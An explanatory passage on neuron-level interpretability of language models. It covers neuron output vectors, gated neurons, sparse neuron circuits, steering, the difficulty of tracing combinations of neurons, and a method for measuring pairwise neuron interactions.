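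### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron's effect on what follows it is simpler than the pattern of inputs that activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the model's running list of numbers. Doubling the activation doubles what the neuron adds, in every text. The neurons in a layer add their vectors independently, so the layer's output is a sum of one term per neuron.

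Judging neurons by what they add can make them look much less mixed. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), one neuron in a Llama model is active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network.

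The conditions that activate a neuron are harder to describe, partly because many current models use gated neurons. These compute two weighted sums of their inputs, apply a curve called SiLU to one of them, and multiply the results. Multiplication lets the inputs interact, so the limit on detecting a sum of 5 no longer applies. If s is the sum of two whole numbers, SiLU(5.5 − s) × (s − 4.5) is positive when s is 5 and negative otherwise. One gated neuron can thus do what would take a transcoder several units. But the effect of each input on the neuron depends on the other inputs, even before any threshold.

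Neurons also seem to work as well for tracing computations as the units learned by sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explanations built from neurons can be just as sparse. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. When a question required an intermediate step, such as identifying a city's state before naming that state's capital, the researchers could change the model's answer by steering small groups of neurons that represented the step. Because neurons are part of the original model, using them leaves no reconstruction error to add back.

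Shone and Dunlap found that adding neurons' output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They also found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Successful steering shows that a change shifts behaviour in a predictable direction on average. Seet and colleagues point out that someone can control a model this way without understanding the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

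### Changing several units at once

Readable neurons would not make a model separable, because later layers can respond to combinations of them. In the Hindustan Times article, Nanda worries mainly about such combinations. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a harmful plan only when a neuron for socks is also active, and descriptions of the two neurons would not reveal this. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs and nearly 5 quadrillion triples, so nobody can examine every combination.

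Facts are one case where many neurons act together. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of the neurons involved represent concepts related to that fact. If several neurons each provide enough support for an answer, removing them one at a time would make each seem unimportant, even though removing them all changes the answer.

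A researcher describes a related problem in the forum discussion *do we need sparsity afterall*. Changing as few as five neurons in a late layer was sometimes enough to flip a decision. For behaviour spread more widely, such as refusing harmful requests, many neurons had to change, and their combined effect was no longer the sum of their individual effects. The researcher had chosen the neurons using slopes, which are reliable only for small changes. These observations are informal, but they fit what we would expect from a linear approximation around one input.

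In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin argues that describing a network's activations as a sum of separate concepts misses information about how the concepts combine. Claflin proposes that the same activations encode both the concepts and how they combine, and trains models to capture the two together. The proposal addresses a real gap, since a list of active concepts doesn't specify what later layers do with them.

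Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team historically aimed to understand models fully, by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team has shifted its priorities towards work with nearer-term uses in AI safety, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey attributes the change mainly to urgent needs, so it doesn't settle whether full decomposition is possible.

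Measuring the interactions is feasible for a single behaviour. Suppose a tester has identified 100 neurons that control subject-verb agreement and wants to know whether their effects add up. For each prompt, the tester runs the model unchanged, then with each neuron switched off, and then with each pair switched off, which takes about 5,000 runs. The mixed difference in the correct verb's score relative to the incorrect verb's measures how strongly each pair interacts. Testing groups of three or more would take far more runs, so a tester would normally first switch off all 100 neurons together and compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones.
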